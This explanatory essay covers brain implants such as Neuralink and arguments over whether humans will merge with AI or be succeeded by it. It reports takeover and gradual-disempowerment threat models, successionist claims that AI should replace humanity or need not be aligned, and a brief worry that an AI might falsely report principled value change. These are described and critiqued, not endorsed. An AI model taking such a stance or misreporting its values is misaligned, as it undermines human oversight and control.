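Noland Arbaugh lost the use of his arms and legs in an accident in 2016. For eight years he worked a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon in Phoenix, Arizona, removed a circle of bone from his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. When he intends to move, neurons near the electrodes fire, the implant sends their signals to a computer by radio, and software converts them into cursor movements. He can now play chess and video games and browse the web, and he has gone back to studying.

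The electrodes in Arbaugh's brain detect his attempts to move, and the AI that interprets them runs outside his brain. The implant does not put thoughts into his head. Vance's magazine profile, *The Merge*, overstates what the device does when it describes Arbaugh as having AI "fused right into his brain".

Within weeks of the operation, some of the threads had slipped out of the first patient's brain, and engineers had to rewrite their software to restore his control of the cursor. By the summer of 2024 only 10 to 15 per cent of his implant was working, compared with 39 per cent of the electrodes in the second patient, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own statements, reports that after further changes the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.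 Neuralink also says its device has caused no serious harm. No health authority has approved the implant for general use.

Neuralink reported 21 participants in January 2026, up from three at the end of 2024. In July 2024, Musk had forecast a thousand by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. The participant clicks on squares that light up in a grid, and the usual formula is

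bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits. In 2017 the best of three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second. Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 in October 2026, which on that grid would mean about 69 correct clicks a minute. Able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10, by Neuralink's figures. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, warns that the record is the company's own figure and that laboratories use different tasks.

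Speech is the more useful test for many patients. The participant tries to say a sentence, electrodes record the activity that would normally move the lips and tongue, and software works out the words. The table compares the main speech results with two typing results, for which participants imagined or attempted finger movements.

| Result | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, Stanford (2023) | 62 | 23.8% |
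| Speech, University of California, San Francisco (2023) | 78 | About 25% |
| Speech, Neuralink (2026) | 75 | 5.8% |
| Typing, faster of two participants in a university-led study | 22 | 1.6% |
| Typing, Neuralink's best | 40 | Not stated |

The first typing result comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Each speech result comes from one person. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) reports that Neuralink's participant, who has ALS, reached 75 words a minute in the first week, but that the company has not published a full paper or explained whether this was his average or his peak. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (iFeng, 2026) reports that the trial will enrol about six people and will mainly count complications in the first year, with speech as a secondary measure.

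The strongest evidence that such a device can become part of someone's life comes from the University of California, Davis. One man with ALS used a speech implant at home for 19 months, producing over 180,000 sentences in more than 3,800 hours of use. His family could start and stop the system without a researcher present. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the man works full time with it.

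Speech decoders usually include a language model, which uses the surrounding words to predict any words the signals leave unclear. This makes the decoders much more accurate, but some words then come from the model's predictions about what people say. A wrong prediction may produce a sensible sentence that the speaker did not intend. For a man who could not otherwise speak, this is a minor drawback, and he can correct the text. It is also the first practical case of a problem specific to merging with AI, that of distinguishing the person's contribution from the machine's.

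Neuralink has also let one participant use his implant to instruct Grok, an AI agent from another of Musk's companies, to carry out tasks on a computer. In the same tests he telephoned his wife in a synthetic voice. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2026) stresses that these are prototypes and that the company has released no figures for their reliability. This is the nearest anyone has come to an implant that exchanges signals with a general AI system, but for now he gives the agent instructions much as other people do by talking to it.

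### Implants that write signals

A merged mind would also need signals going from the machine to the brain. The most successful devices of this kind are cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses and deliver them to the auditory nerve. The Economist reported in 2018 that over 300,000 people had one. Deep brain stimulation acts on the brain itself, but its pulses carry no message. Columbia Engineering's *Brains and machines* describes another device that detects the start of an epileptic seizure and responds with a pulse.

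Researchers have also given people simple sensations by stimulating the cortex. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh gave a paralysed man using a robotic arm a sense of touch in the hand. His median time on a set of grasping tasks fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. In the same year, a team in Spain reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters and simple shapes as patterns of light. Neuralink has never put its vision implant, Blindsight, in a person, and Clubic reports that the company has published results only from monkeys.

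So an implant can make someone hear a sound, feel a touch or see a spot of light, but no implant can give them a belief, a memory of someone else's holiday or an understanding of French. Scientists do not know which neurons a device would have to stimulate to do that, since the pattern would presumably differ from person to person.

### Replacing tissue and emulating brains

The experiment that most resembles the work of Moravec's surgeon involved the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The researchers recorded the signals in one part of the hippocampus while a patient memorised pictures, built a mathematical model of how the next part responded, and then stimulated that part with the pattern the model predicted. The patients' scores on two memory tests rose by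 35 to 37 per cent. But the device supported tissue that was still working, whereas Moravec's surgeon would have replaced the tissue with the model.

The biologist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing an ageing cortex with young cells, gradually enough for the new tissue to take over the old tissue's functions. He joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds medical research, to pursue this. The experiments so far have mostly been in mice. The treatment would give a patient a younger brain but would not merge it with AI.

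Whole brain emulation would need a complete wiring map and a good model of what each neuron does. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and forty years later no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. The largest complete map released by the end of 2025 covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

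Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier map of a fly's brain into a working simulation. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments on real flies. This is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as the same simple unit and estimates connection strength by counting synapses. The model represents how a fly's brain is wired for feeding, but it omits most of the brain's chemical signals, the ability to learn, and anything a particular fly had learned. An emulation that was supposed to be Dave, Chalmers's patient, would need all three.

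### Would a faster connection make one mind?

Musk argues that a person and an AI are separate because the channel between them is slow, and that a fast enough implant would make them one. He still expected that speed in October 2026, when he wrote that output from Neuralink's implant would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as reported in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

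Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, give a reason to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimated how much information people express in many kinds of behaviour. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so she produces about ten bits a second. Speech, competitive video games and memory contests gave similar figures, although the senses take in roughly a billion bits a second. If our fingers set the limit, some of these activities should have given higher figures. Zheng and Meister concluded that the limit is in the brain, and that a telephone would serve Musk just as well.

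The results from implants fit this estimate so far. By the same arithmetic, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second. The cursor record of 11.32 bits per second took years of engineering to reach and is only slightly better than an ordinary person with a mouse. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for a device made by Paradromics, but the tests were on sheep. The company played tones to the sheep and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. That shows how much a device can read from a brain, not how much a person can deliberately say with one.

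The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) replied that the estimate is too low for the brain as a whole, because controlling a moving body requires far more than ten bits per second, most of it unconscious. An implant might read this unconscious activity, or a half-formed mental picture that would take minutes to describe. *Humanity's Next Leap* describes a hypothetical AI that reads the connections between someone's ideas, including some she hasn't noticed, and writes the essay she had in mind. This may be the best hope for a faster channel. But if she hasn't worked out what she thinks, the AI must do some of the thinking for her, and she will have to read the essay at the usual speed to find out whether she agrees.

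Bostrom had raised a related objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that a large part of the cortex is devoted to interpreting them. The slow part is making sense of this input, which an implant would not speed up. A computer also could not simply load knowledge into the brain, because computers exchange files in standard formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. People share ideas through language instead, which needs no implant. Bostrom allowed that a brain might learn over time to use an implant's signals, as it learns to use signals from the eyes. His objection is therefore strongest against a quick upgrade for adults and weaker against an implant used since childhood.

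Even if the engineers succeed, bandwidth alone would not turn two minds into one. A video call carries millions of bits per second in each direction, and the callers are still two people. The two halves of a brain seem to form one mind partly because some 200 million nerve fibres connect them, but also because they grew up together, share a body and depend on each other for ordinary tasks. Bandwidth may be necessary, but the other requirements are harder to engineer. One is that the two parts want the same things, which raises the question of whose values a merged mind would have.

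### Alexander's argument that we won't merge

Scott Alexander, who invented the murder pill thought experiment, gives three reasons in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) for thinking that humans will not merge with AI "by default".

He argues that people have never merged with their tools, even where they could. Surgeons could implant a sword or a gun in someone's arm, but this would be a terrible idea. Merging with AI would also be much harder than connecting to it. A calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand, and a real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still yours. Finally, a combination of human and AI would soon be worse than an AI alone.

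Alexander bases this last point on chess. The computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For about ten years afterwards, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, much as Vinge had hoped when he proposed tournaments for such teams in 1993. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner no longer added anything. Alexander expects a similar period for work in general and thinks it will end long before anyone can merge. He thinks a few eccentric rich people may merge later, but they will be only slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

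The first reason is the weakest. Millions of people have tools inside their bodies, from pacemakers to cochlear implants, because these tools, unlike a sword, work better there. Arbaugh's implant is useful to him because he cannot move a mouse by hand, and it would be nearly useless to Alexander, who can. That supports a narrower version of the claim, that healthy people will not have brain surgery to implant a tool they can already hold.

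The chess argument is much stronger. The best reply is that chess has a fixed goal, checkmate, so the human can contribute only skill, and she contributes nothing once the program has more of it. In most of life, someone also has to decide what is worth doing. *Humanity's Next Leap* compares the future human to the head of a vast company staffed by AIs, limited mainly by the quality of the goals she sets. On this view, a human partner could remain essential even if every AI were cleverer than her, because the result is supposed to be good for her.

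But the head of a company can tell her employees what she wants and check that they are doing it without joining her brain to theirs, and AI that obeys her would let her do the same without surgery. The reply keeps a role for people but removes much of the reason for an implant. The one possible use left is supervision. If AIs act too fast for anyone to follow, an implant that helped her understand them might keep her in charge, provided that understanding can be sped up at all.

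This may also weaken Phoenix's argument about the colleague. A worker with an implant might well outperform one without it, but their employer can compare both with an AI that needs no salary. By the time implants improve thinking, the AI may be the obvious choice. Competition would push people towards merging only while they were competing mainly with each other.

Torres (2026) raises a different objection in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. Even if merging worked, someone would own the computers that ran digital minds, and Torres expects the rich to keep the opportunity for themselves. Bernal imagined in 1929 that humanity would divide because most people would not want to change, whereas Torres expects that most would not be allowed to.

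### How fast implants and AI are improving

Cursor control rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to 11.32 in 2026. Taken at face value, that is a doubling about every six years, though the tasks were not identical. Decoded speech became about four times as accurate between 2023 and 2026 but hardly any faster.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later. That is more than 270 times as long, or a doubling about every four and a half months.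 METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

Bits per second and hours of work measure different things, and a system that can do 16 hours of programming is not 270 times as intelligent as one that can do a few minutes. Better AI also improves decoders, so implants gain something from its progress. The difference between the two trends still matters to Musk's plan. Implants have been catching up with what healthy people do with their hands and voices, and if Zheng and Meister are right, their progress will slow once they reach that level. There is no such reason for AI to stop at the human level. Each new implant also requires an operation, a consenting patient and at least a year of watching for complications, while a company can give a new AI model to millions of people on the day it is released.

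## 2015 to 2026: gradual transition or replacement by successor minds

If AI keeps improving much faster than implants do, newly made minds may run most of the world before anyone has merged with one. People who hope to merge usually see that as the outcome to avoid. Others would welcome it, and their arguments make it harder to say how a gradual transition differs from replacement.

### Who wants AI to succeed us

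At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Their disagreement about AI apparently ended the friendship, according to a press report that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten. Calling a preference for humans "specieist" likens it to racism, so anyone who defends the preference has to give a reason for it.

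Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, thinks either AIs or humans augmented with AI will inevitably succeed us. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he proposed at an event in 2023 that people should not resist the rise of AI and should celebrate its achievements as extensions of our civilisation. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

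Countries can sometimes restrain a technology without a world government, though. The United States, Britain and China all prevent clinics from starting pregnancies with edited embryos. AI would be harder to restrain because there is far more money in it. Sutton's argument also leaves open which kind of successor we would get. He seems to expect one kind after the other, since Turing Post quotes him as saying that "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs" would follow us. Merger would then be a stage before AIs succeed us.

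Sutton told Patel that we can choose to celebrate AIs as our offspring or to be horrified because they are not us. Patel answered that the Nazis were humans too, and that we would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of them. Calling AIs our offspring therefore does not settle whether to trust them. In a Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. This does not address the fear of being killed, which is not usually a worry about DNA.

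The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective. He thinks humans cannot stay in charge for ever, and wants people to work out what a "worthy successor" would be like before they build one. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers. He discussed which kinds of succession to avoid in an interview with Wright (2026), and he asks scientists and philosophers about succession on his podcast. In Faggella's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Joe Carlsmith says the successor should be a whole civilisation, wiser than ours and equipped with AI.

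Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a report by Sigal Samuel, called for a new humanism to oppose the successionists. In a passage quoted in Torres's *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Samuel defines successionists as people who regard AI as our rightful heir and think it wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. Successionists of this kind want our values to be replaced rather than kept.

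Rudolf Laine, who published a series of essays against successionism that year on his blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two versions of it. One is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. The other is the view that no humans need to be left to experience it, because the experiences of AIs could make the universe just as good or better. Someone who wants a wise AI to govern a world full of people could accept the first and reject the second.

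Musk seems to have moved towards Page. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (post reproduced in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, although he did not quite say so. Altman had used "biological bootloader" in 2017 for the fate he hoped merger would prevent. Torres reports that in May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

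### The argument in premises

The argument that a gradual transition differs from replacement runs roughly as follows:

1. If a change is gradual and the later beings keep the earlier beings' values, the later beings continue the earlier ones and do not replace them.
2. If a change is abrupt, or the later beings do not keep those values, they replace the earlier ones.
3. Merger and genetic enhancement would be gradual and would keep our values.
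4. Newly made AIs would take over abruptly, or would not keep our values.
5. Therefore merged and enhanced people would continue humanity, and newly made AIs would replace it.

The statements about merger and AI are forecasts, and either could be wrong. But we can already test the two general statements, about what counts as continuing and what counts as replacing, by imagining cases. A change can be gradual or abrupt, and the values can last or not, which gives four combinations. For each, the table gives a case that most people would probably call continuation and one they would probably call replacement.

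| | Looks like continuation | Looks like replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, values kept | Over two centuries, people exchange their brains for artificial parts and go on loving the same things | Over three centuries, people stop having children, and AIs that share their values carry on |
| Gradual, values lost | Over a thousand years, Europeans give up much of what their ancestors lived for | Over several decades, AIs take over work, government and culture, and people lose all influence |
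| Abrupt, values kept | Everyone chooses to get the same implant on one day, and wakes up with the same loyalties | A virus kills everyone, and AIs built to hold human values inherit the earth |
| Abrupt, values lost | A drug in the water removes everyone's conscience overnight | An AI kills everyone and turns the planet into paperclips |

Every combination of pace and values has examples on both sides, so gradualness and kept values together do not settle whether a change is a transition or a replacement. A few of these verdicts are open to dispute. If everyone in a town lost their conscience, for example, a husband might well say that his wife was gone, but few people would say that a new population had moved in.

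The virus case comes from a real proposal. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should protect them from extinction. If that became impossible, they suggest, we could make successors to preserve and hand down this value. In a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they explain that engineers would instruct an AI system to have behavioural dispositions typical of human beings and as much knowledge as possible, so the successors would not be uploads. Glannon had asked whether value could emerge from creating such beings at all. If they were conscious, their existence might be much better than an empty planet, but a dying woman would have no reason to think that she or her family had survived in them.

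### A last generation without children

The hardest case for the argument is one in which people freely choose to bring up AIs instead of having children. They read to the AIs, argue with them and scold them for being unkind, and the AIs grow up to care about friendship, fairness and jokes. The last humans die of old age with their AI children beside them.

Three hundred years later, the society that merged and the society of minds that humans built and raised might be exactly alike, with the same laws, songs and family quarrels, and no living tissue in either. The minds in the merged society would have grown out of human brains, but both societies would have inherited the same values from us by small steps. In that case, a difference in values couldn't be what makes the built society a replacement and the merged one a continuation.

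A defender of merger might say that the AIs only imitate human values, because holding them requires a human body or brain. But the merged people no longer have brains, so by that standard they have lost those values too. She might instead say that the merged people's values are authentic because they have a continuous history back to living humans. The AIs' values also have such a history, which is more like the way children get their values than surgery is. She could also agree, without contradiction, that the AIs continue humanity, but she would then be accepting a peaceful form of succession.

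Some people accept replacement by successor minds. Astral Codex Ten sketches a hopeful future in which humans either stay on earth or die out, perhaps because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships", while cyborgs and robots settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. Anyone who finds this future sad needs a reason other than the heirs' values.

### Survival, consent and taking part

The merged people may still be alive, whereas the last generation is dead. If Dave survives his hundred operations, a society of people like him still contains its original members. This matters enormously to Dave, but humanity has always continued through people dying and others taking their place, so the deaths of existing people alone can't make a change a replacement. Otherwise the genetic route would also be replacement, since the parents die and only their enhanced children live on.

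Humanity could also be replaced even if everyone survived. Suppose medicine allows the last human generation to live for thousands of years, among AIs that greatly outnumber them and make every important decision. It would still be natural to say that the AIs had taken humanity's place.

It also matters whether humans consent to the change or are replaced by force. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would want to stop them. He thinks this would be no more specieist than it would have been racist for Native Americans to oppose their own extermination, since the rights to life, liberty and property are enough to explain the resistance. He would be most willing to accept AIs as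 successors if they did not replace us by force.

This distinguishes conquest from peaceful change, but the last generation's case was peaceful. Still, its members did not exactly consent to the end of humanity. One couple wanted to travel, another could not face the sleepless nights, and both assumed that other people would have children. Each decision was free, but nobody decided to end humanity. Merger has the same problem. A man who gets an implant to keep his job has agreed to an implant, not to the disappearance of unaltered humans, and the children of a merged society may never get a realistic chance to refuse. If a change is a replacement unless people consent to the overall result, they would have to debate that result and agree to it together, whichever route they took.

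Another possible difference is that merged people take part in what happens next, such as writing songs and running cities, whereas in a replacement the last human generation watches others do it. But the people who brought up the AIs took part as parents and teachers do, and most of what anyone contributes to the distant future comes through raising and teaching others. Merged people, meanwhile, may contribute very little if the artificial parts of their minds do nearly all the thinking.

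These considerations may still matter in combination. A change that everyone survives, agrees to and helps to shape is much easier to accept than one that lacks all three features, and merger could in principle have them for the people who choose it. The arrival of newly made AIs could have them too, if the AIs lived alongside people and did not take over. So we should worry about how people fare during the change, which depends only partly on whether the new minds grew out of old ones.

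### Favouring our own

Perhaps we need no further difference, because we may simply prefer our own kind. A mother would refuse to exchange her son for a kinder and cleverer boy, and nobody would call this a prejudice. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to human beings in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He also imagined superior aliens arriving, and thought we should ask anyone inclined to side with them whose side they were on.

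Laine similarly argues that you may have goals just because you have them, and protect yourself and your descendants without first proving that this would be best for the universe. One reader objected that the founders of AI companies could defend their plans the same way, and that AIs could eventually use the argument to defend taking over. But loyalty usually has limits. A mother may spend her money on her own son, but not steal another child's kidney for him. Declining to build a successor takes nothing from anybody, since minds that don't exist have no claim to be made, which is very different from taking the future away from people who are already here. The argument becomes more difficult once conscious AIs exist, because they would have interests that we could harm.

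Loyalty to our own side also leaves open who belongs to it. Families adopt children who share none of their genes and love them no less, so the last generation could feel the same loyalty towards the AIs it brought up. Sutton is partly right that who belongs is a matter of choice. A bodiless posthuman with a mind a thousand times faster than ours might seem less like one of us than a modest AI raised in a family home.

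The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a more precise reason in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), published after his death. He holds that if a valuable thing exists, we have a reason to keep that very thing, even if we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Otherwise we would care only about the amount of value in the world, and treat valuable things as mere containers for it. He also thinks it reasonable to treasure something because of its place in one's own life, such as the pencil eraser he had used since he became a lecturer in 1963. It had worn down from a cube to something like a ball, and he would have hated to lose it, even if someone had given him another of exactly the same shape and dingy colour.

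The example of Cohen's eraser supports the case for merger better than an appeal to values does. The eraser changed a great deal by small degrees but was still the thing Cohen cared about, and a perfect replica would not have been. If humanity is like this, merged people could correspond to the worn eraser, and AIs with our values to the replica. This difference between the two cases doesn't depend on how good either society is.

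But the comparison with Cohen's eraser comes with conditions that many transhumanists will dislike. Cohen would let a large enough gain in value outweigh the reason to conserve a thing, and successionists believe the gain from replacing humanity would be immense. The comparison also holds only if humanity survives the merger, and replacing its parts gradually would raise the same questions about identity as the ship of Theseus. Finally, people who want to conserve humanity have a reason to be wary of changing it drastically by any route.

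Laine makes a related point by imagining a visitor who offers to replace a forest's trees with plastic plants and drones that have more greenness, more birdsong, and more of any other quality you say you like. Laine thinks it would be foolish to accept, because no list of qualities captures what you value in the forest. A reader replied that plastic plants are too easy to reject, and described a forest with trees as tall as redwoods, walnuts and peaches to pick, streams, fireflies, and no ticks. Loggers have already made many American forests much poorer than they were, so it would be strange to insist on keeping them just as they are. The reader is right that a forest can be improved, but the reader's version is still a forest, and we can recognise it as better because we already know and love forests.

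### Hanson on distant descendants

In blog posts such as *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. Even if nobody ever built an AI, our descendants would eventually differ from us in their habits, their loyalties and probably their bodies, and many of us would dislike what they had become. We don't usually conclude that they would have replaced us, or that we should prevent them from existing. Hanson therefore asks why we should judge AIs more harshly, when they too would come from us and inherit much of our culture.

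This is a serious challenge to anyone who relies on similarity, because distant human descendants, like AIs, may not resemble us enough to count as our heirs. Requiring only descent would include AIs, in Roden's wide sense of descent. One reader of Laine's essays disagreed with successionism but felt no more attached to human beings ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs.

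The comparison helps successionists less when we consider how the difference arises. When culture changes over four hundred generations, each generation lives alongside the next, brings it up and usually loves it, so none has to hand everything to strangers. Parents find some of their children's values strange, but they can argue with them and often win. AIs could differ from us as much as those distant descendants within a few years, while we were still alive to suffer from it. Someone can care more about her grandchildren than about people in the year 12,000 without being inconsistent, just as she cares more about her own street than about a distant city.

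If our biological descendants might drift so far that we would hate what they did, as Hanson argues, that could be a reason to worry more about them rather than less about AI. He has at least shown that "they would be our descendants" is a weak reassurance, and it is no stronger when transhumanists say it about people who have merged with AI.

### Which heirs would be acceptable

Another approach is to ask what a successor would need to be worth having, whatever its origins. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes several conditions besides the absence of force. One is that the successors should be conscious, since the disappearance of consciousness from the universe would be a great loss, perhaps a total one. He worries that consciousness may require a special kind of information processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them.

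He would also prefer many distinct individuals to one enormous mind, and he hopes that art, philosophy and curiosity will continue. Companies already run millions of copies of the same AI model, but copies that worked together might act more like a single mind than a society of individuals. Almost any intelligent agent would have some curiosity, since even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them. But music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, so a mind optimised solely for one goal might have no use for it.

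The AIs that the last generation brought up could meet all of these conditions, while some forms of merger might not. The couple in Ngo's story, who fuse into one mind and spend more and more time in a hivemind, would struggle to meet the condition about individuals. Bostrom's uploads, who hire one specialised module after another, might end up without consciousness. Alexander does not expect acceptable AI or merger to come about by default. He thinks that making a successor we could be proud of would take the same work as making an AI we could trust with decisions about humanity's fate.

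Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, similarly doesn't tie humanity's value to its biology. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, he says he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish and to bring more flourishing to the world around it, not because we are *Homo sapiens*. For the purpose of his argument, he counts any new moral agents we might give rise to as part of humanity. He also thinks that keeping humanity exactly as it is for ever could waste much of its potential. But he is not a successionist, because he regards an AI that took control and wasted that potential as one of the greatest dangers we face.

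On Ord's view, the origin of our heirs matters less than what they do and how well their lives go. This explains why the paperclip future is a disaster and why the virus case is not a complete disaster. It does not fully explain why people would grieve for the last generation. If the AIs flourished more than that generation's grandchildren would have, Ord's view alone would give no reason for regret, but many people would regret the outcome anyway.

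Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing many important decisions to AIs. According to the piece, these should be AIs that would change their values in response to careful philosophical thought. If they locked in something close to our current values, they would probably miss almost all the value that the future could contain, so keeping our values might even be harmful. This position is hard to reconcile with value continuity, unless we describe our values abstractly enough to include a willingness to revise the rest. Critics of successionism may find the proposal too trusting, because an AI might report that it had reasoned its way to a better morality when its values had merely drifted, and people would have difficulty checking.

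### Critics who count merger as an ending

The philosopher Émile Torres opposes both merger and replacement, and rejects the view, common among transhumanists, that merger is the humane alternative. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres describes a quarrel within a larger movement that wants posthumans to take over from our species. AI successionists want these posthumans to be new and separate minds, while their opponents want them to be "extensions of us", made by transforming human beings. Torres calls both camps pro-extinctionist, and says in the article on Altman's plans that uploaded people would differ so much from biological humans that they would form a new species.

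Torres distinguishes the coexistence view, in which people create or become posthumans who live alongside unaltered humans, from the replacement view, in which posthumans displace unaltered humans altogether. Torres thinks coexistence would soon lead to replacement, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary people and would want the land and energy that ordinary people used.

This argument moves too quickly from uselessness to extinction. People make some sacrifices to look after elderly parents and keep nature reserves, so posthumans who kept human values might do something similar. Torres admits that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never publicly say that our species should die out, so it seems unfair to class his hopes for longer lives with extinctionism. But Torres is right that promises about merger cover only the people who merge. Many Americans surveyed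 in 2026 would have refused the technology however large the benefit. Bernal's human zoo suggests that posthumans who were once their neighbours could be as dangerous to them as machines.

In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future* (2022), the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel argues that people who plan for the very long term should try to avoid futures in which humanity no longer exists in a recognisable form, including those in which people have altered themselves beyond recognition. He would object to such a future even if people reached it slowly and voluntarily.

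Hoel's position treats merger and new AIs alike, so the last generation's case is not a problem for him. But it is hard to say where human life stops. Vaccines, contraception and reading have changed it enormously, and few people want to give them up. A defender can reply that a vague boundary may still be worth respecting, as the one between childhood and adulthood is. Yet many of the things Hoel wants to preserve might survive if people lived to 170, and some could be lost if biologically ordinary humans never left their bedrooms. Biology seems to be a rough guide to what he cares about, though that is sometimes the best guide available when a mistake would be permanent.

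### Gradual disempowerment

The table's example of a gradual replacement that nobody wants comes from Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could happen without a robot uprising or a secret plot. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and songs and beliefs spread only if people pass them on.

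As AIs become cheaper and better than people at each of these roles, that dependence weakens. A firm that replaces its staff has less reason to care what they want, and a government that taxes AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or fear their strikes. These changes can reinforce each other. Rich AI companies can lobby for rules that help them grow, while articles and videos made by AI persuade people that all this is normal. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Laine compare the danger to what happens in some oil states, where rulers can live on oil money and neglect the population.

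Each step may look sensible. A hospital manager saves lives by buying a diagnostic system, and may lose patients to a nearby hospital if she refuses. People might never notice a break, and might even feel more comfortable each year. After some decades they could still be alive and still hold the same values, but have no means of acting on them. The institutions around them would pursue whatever goals had won in competition. The small steps would then have made replacement easier, because none of them gave people a good occasion to object.

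One reply is that people with honest and capable AI advisers would get plenty of warning. They could ask how a proposed law would affect human influence in thirty years, and reject it if they disliked the answer. This would help a great deal if the advice were sound and people could still act together. It would help less if each person or country gained by ignoring the advice, as happens with overfishing. An arrangement that everyone can see is bad may last a long time if whoever leaves it first would be worse off.

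Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a view held in San Francisco that humanity should entrust the direction of its future to a benevolent AI and live comfortably under its care. She quotes a recent essay by Alexander, who would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, provided we had found it to be fully aligned. Alexander's test of force would allow this if people agreed to it. Teslo wonders how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

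In a deliberate handover to AI, people would lose much of what they would lose through gradual disempowerment, even if they survived and the AI kept their values. But a handover would at least have a date, so people could debate it beforehand, vote on it, and perhaps insist on a trial period in which they could reverse the decision. Nobody can schedule a vote on gradual disempowerment, and by the time most people wanted one, the result might no longer be binding.

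## 2025 to 2026: which route is more likely to keep human values

Some people who don't want to hand the future to AI would like to make humans smarter first. They think enhanced people would keep human motives, whereas a newly made mind might have almost any motives. Critics answer that we would have less control over enhanced people than over an AI.

### Cleverer people to solve a hard problem

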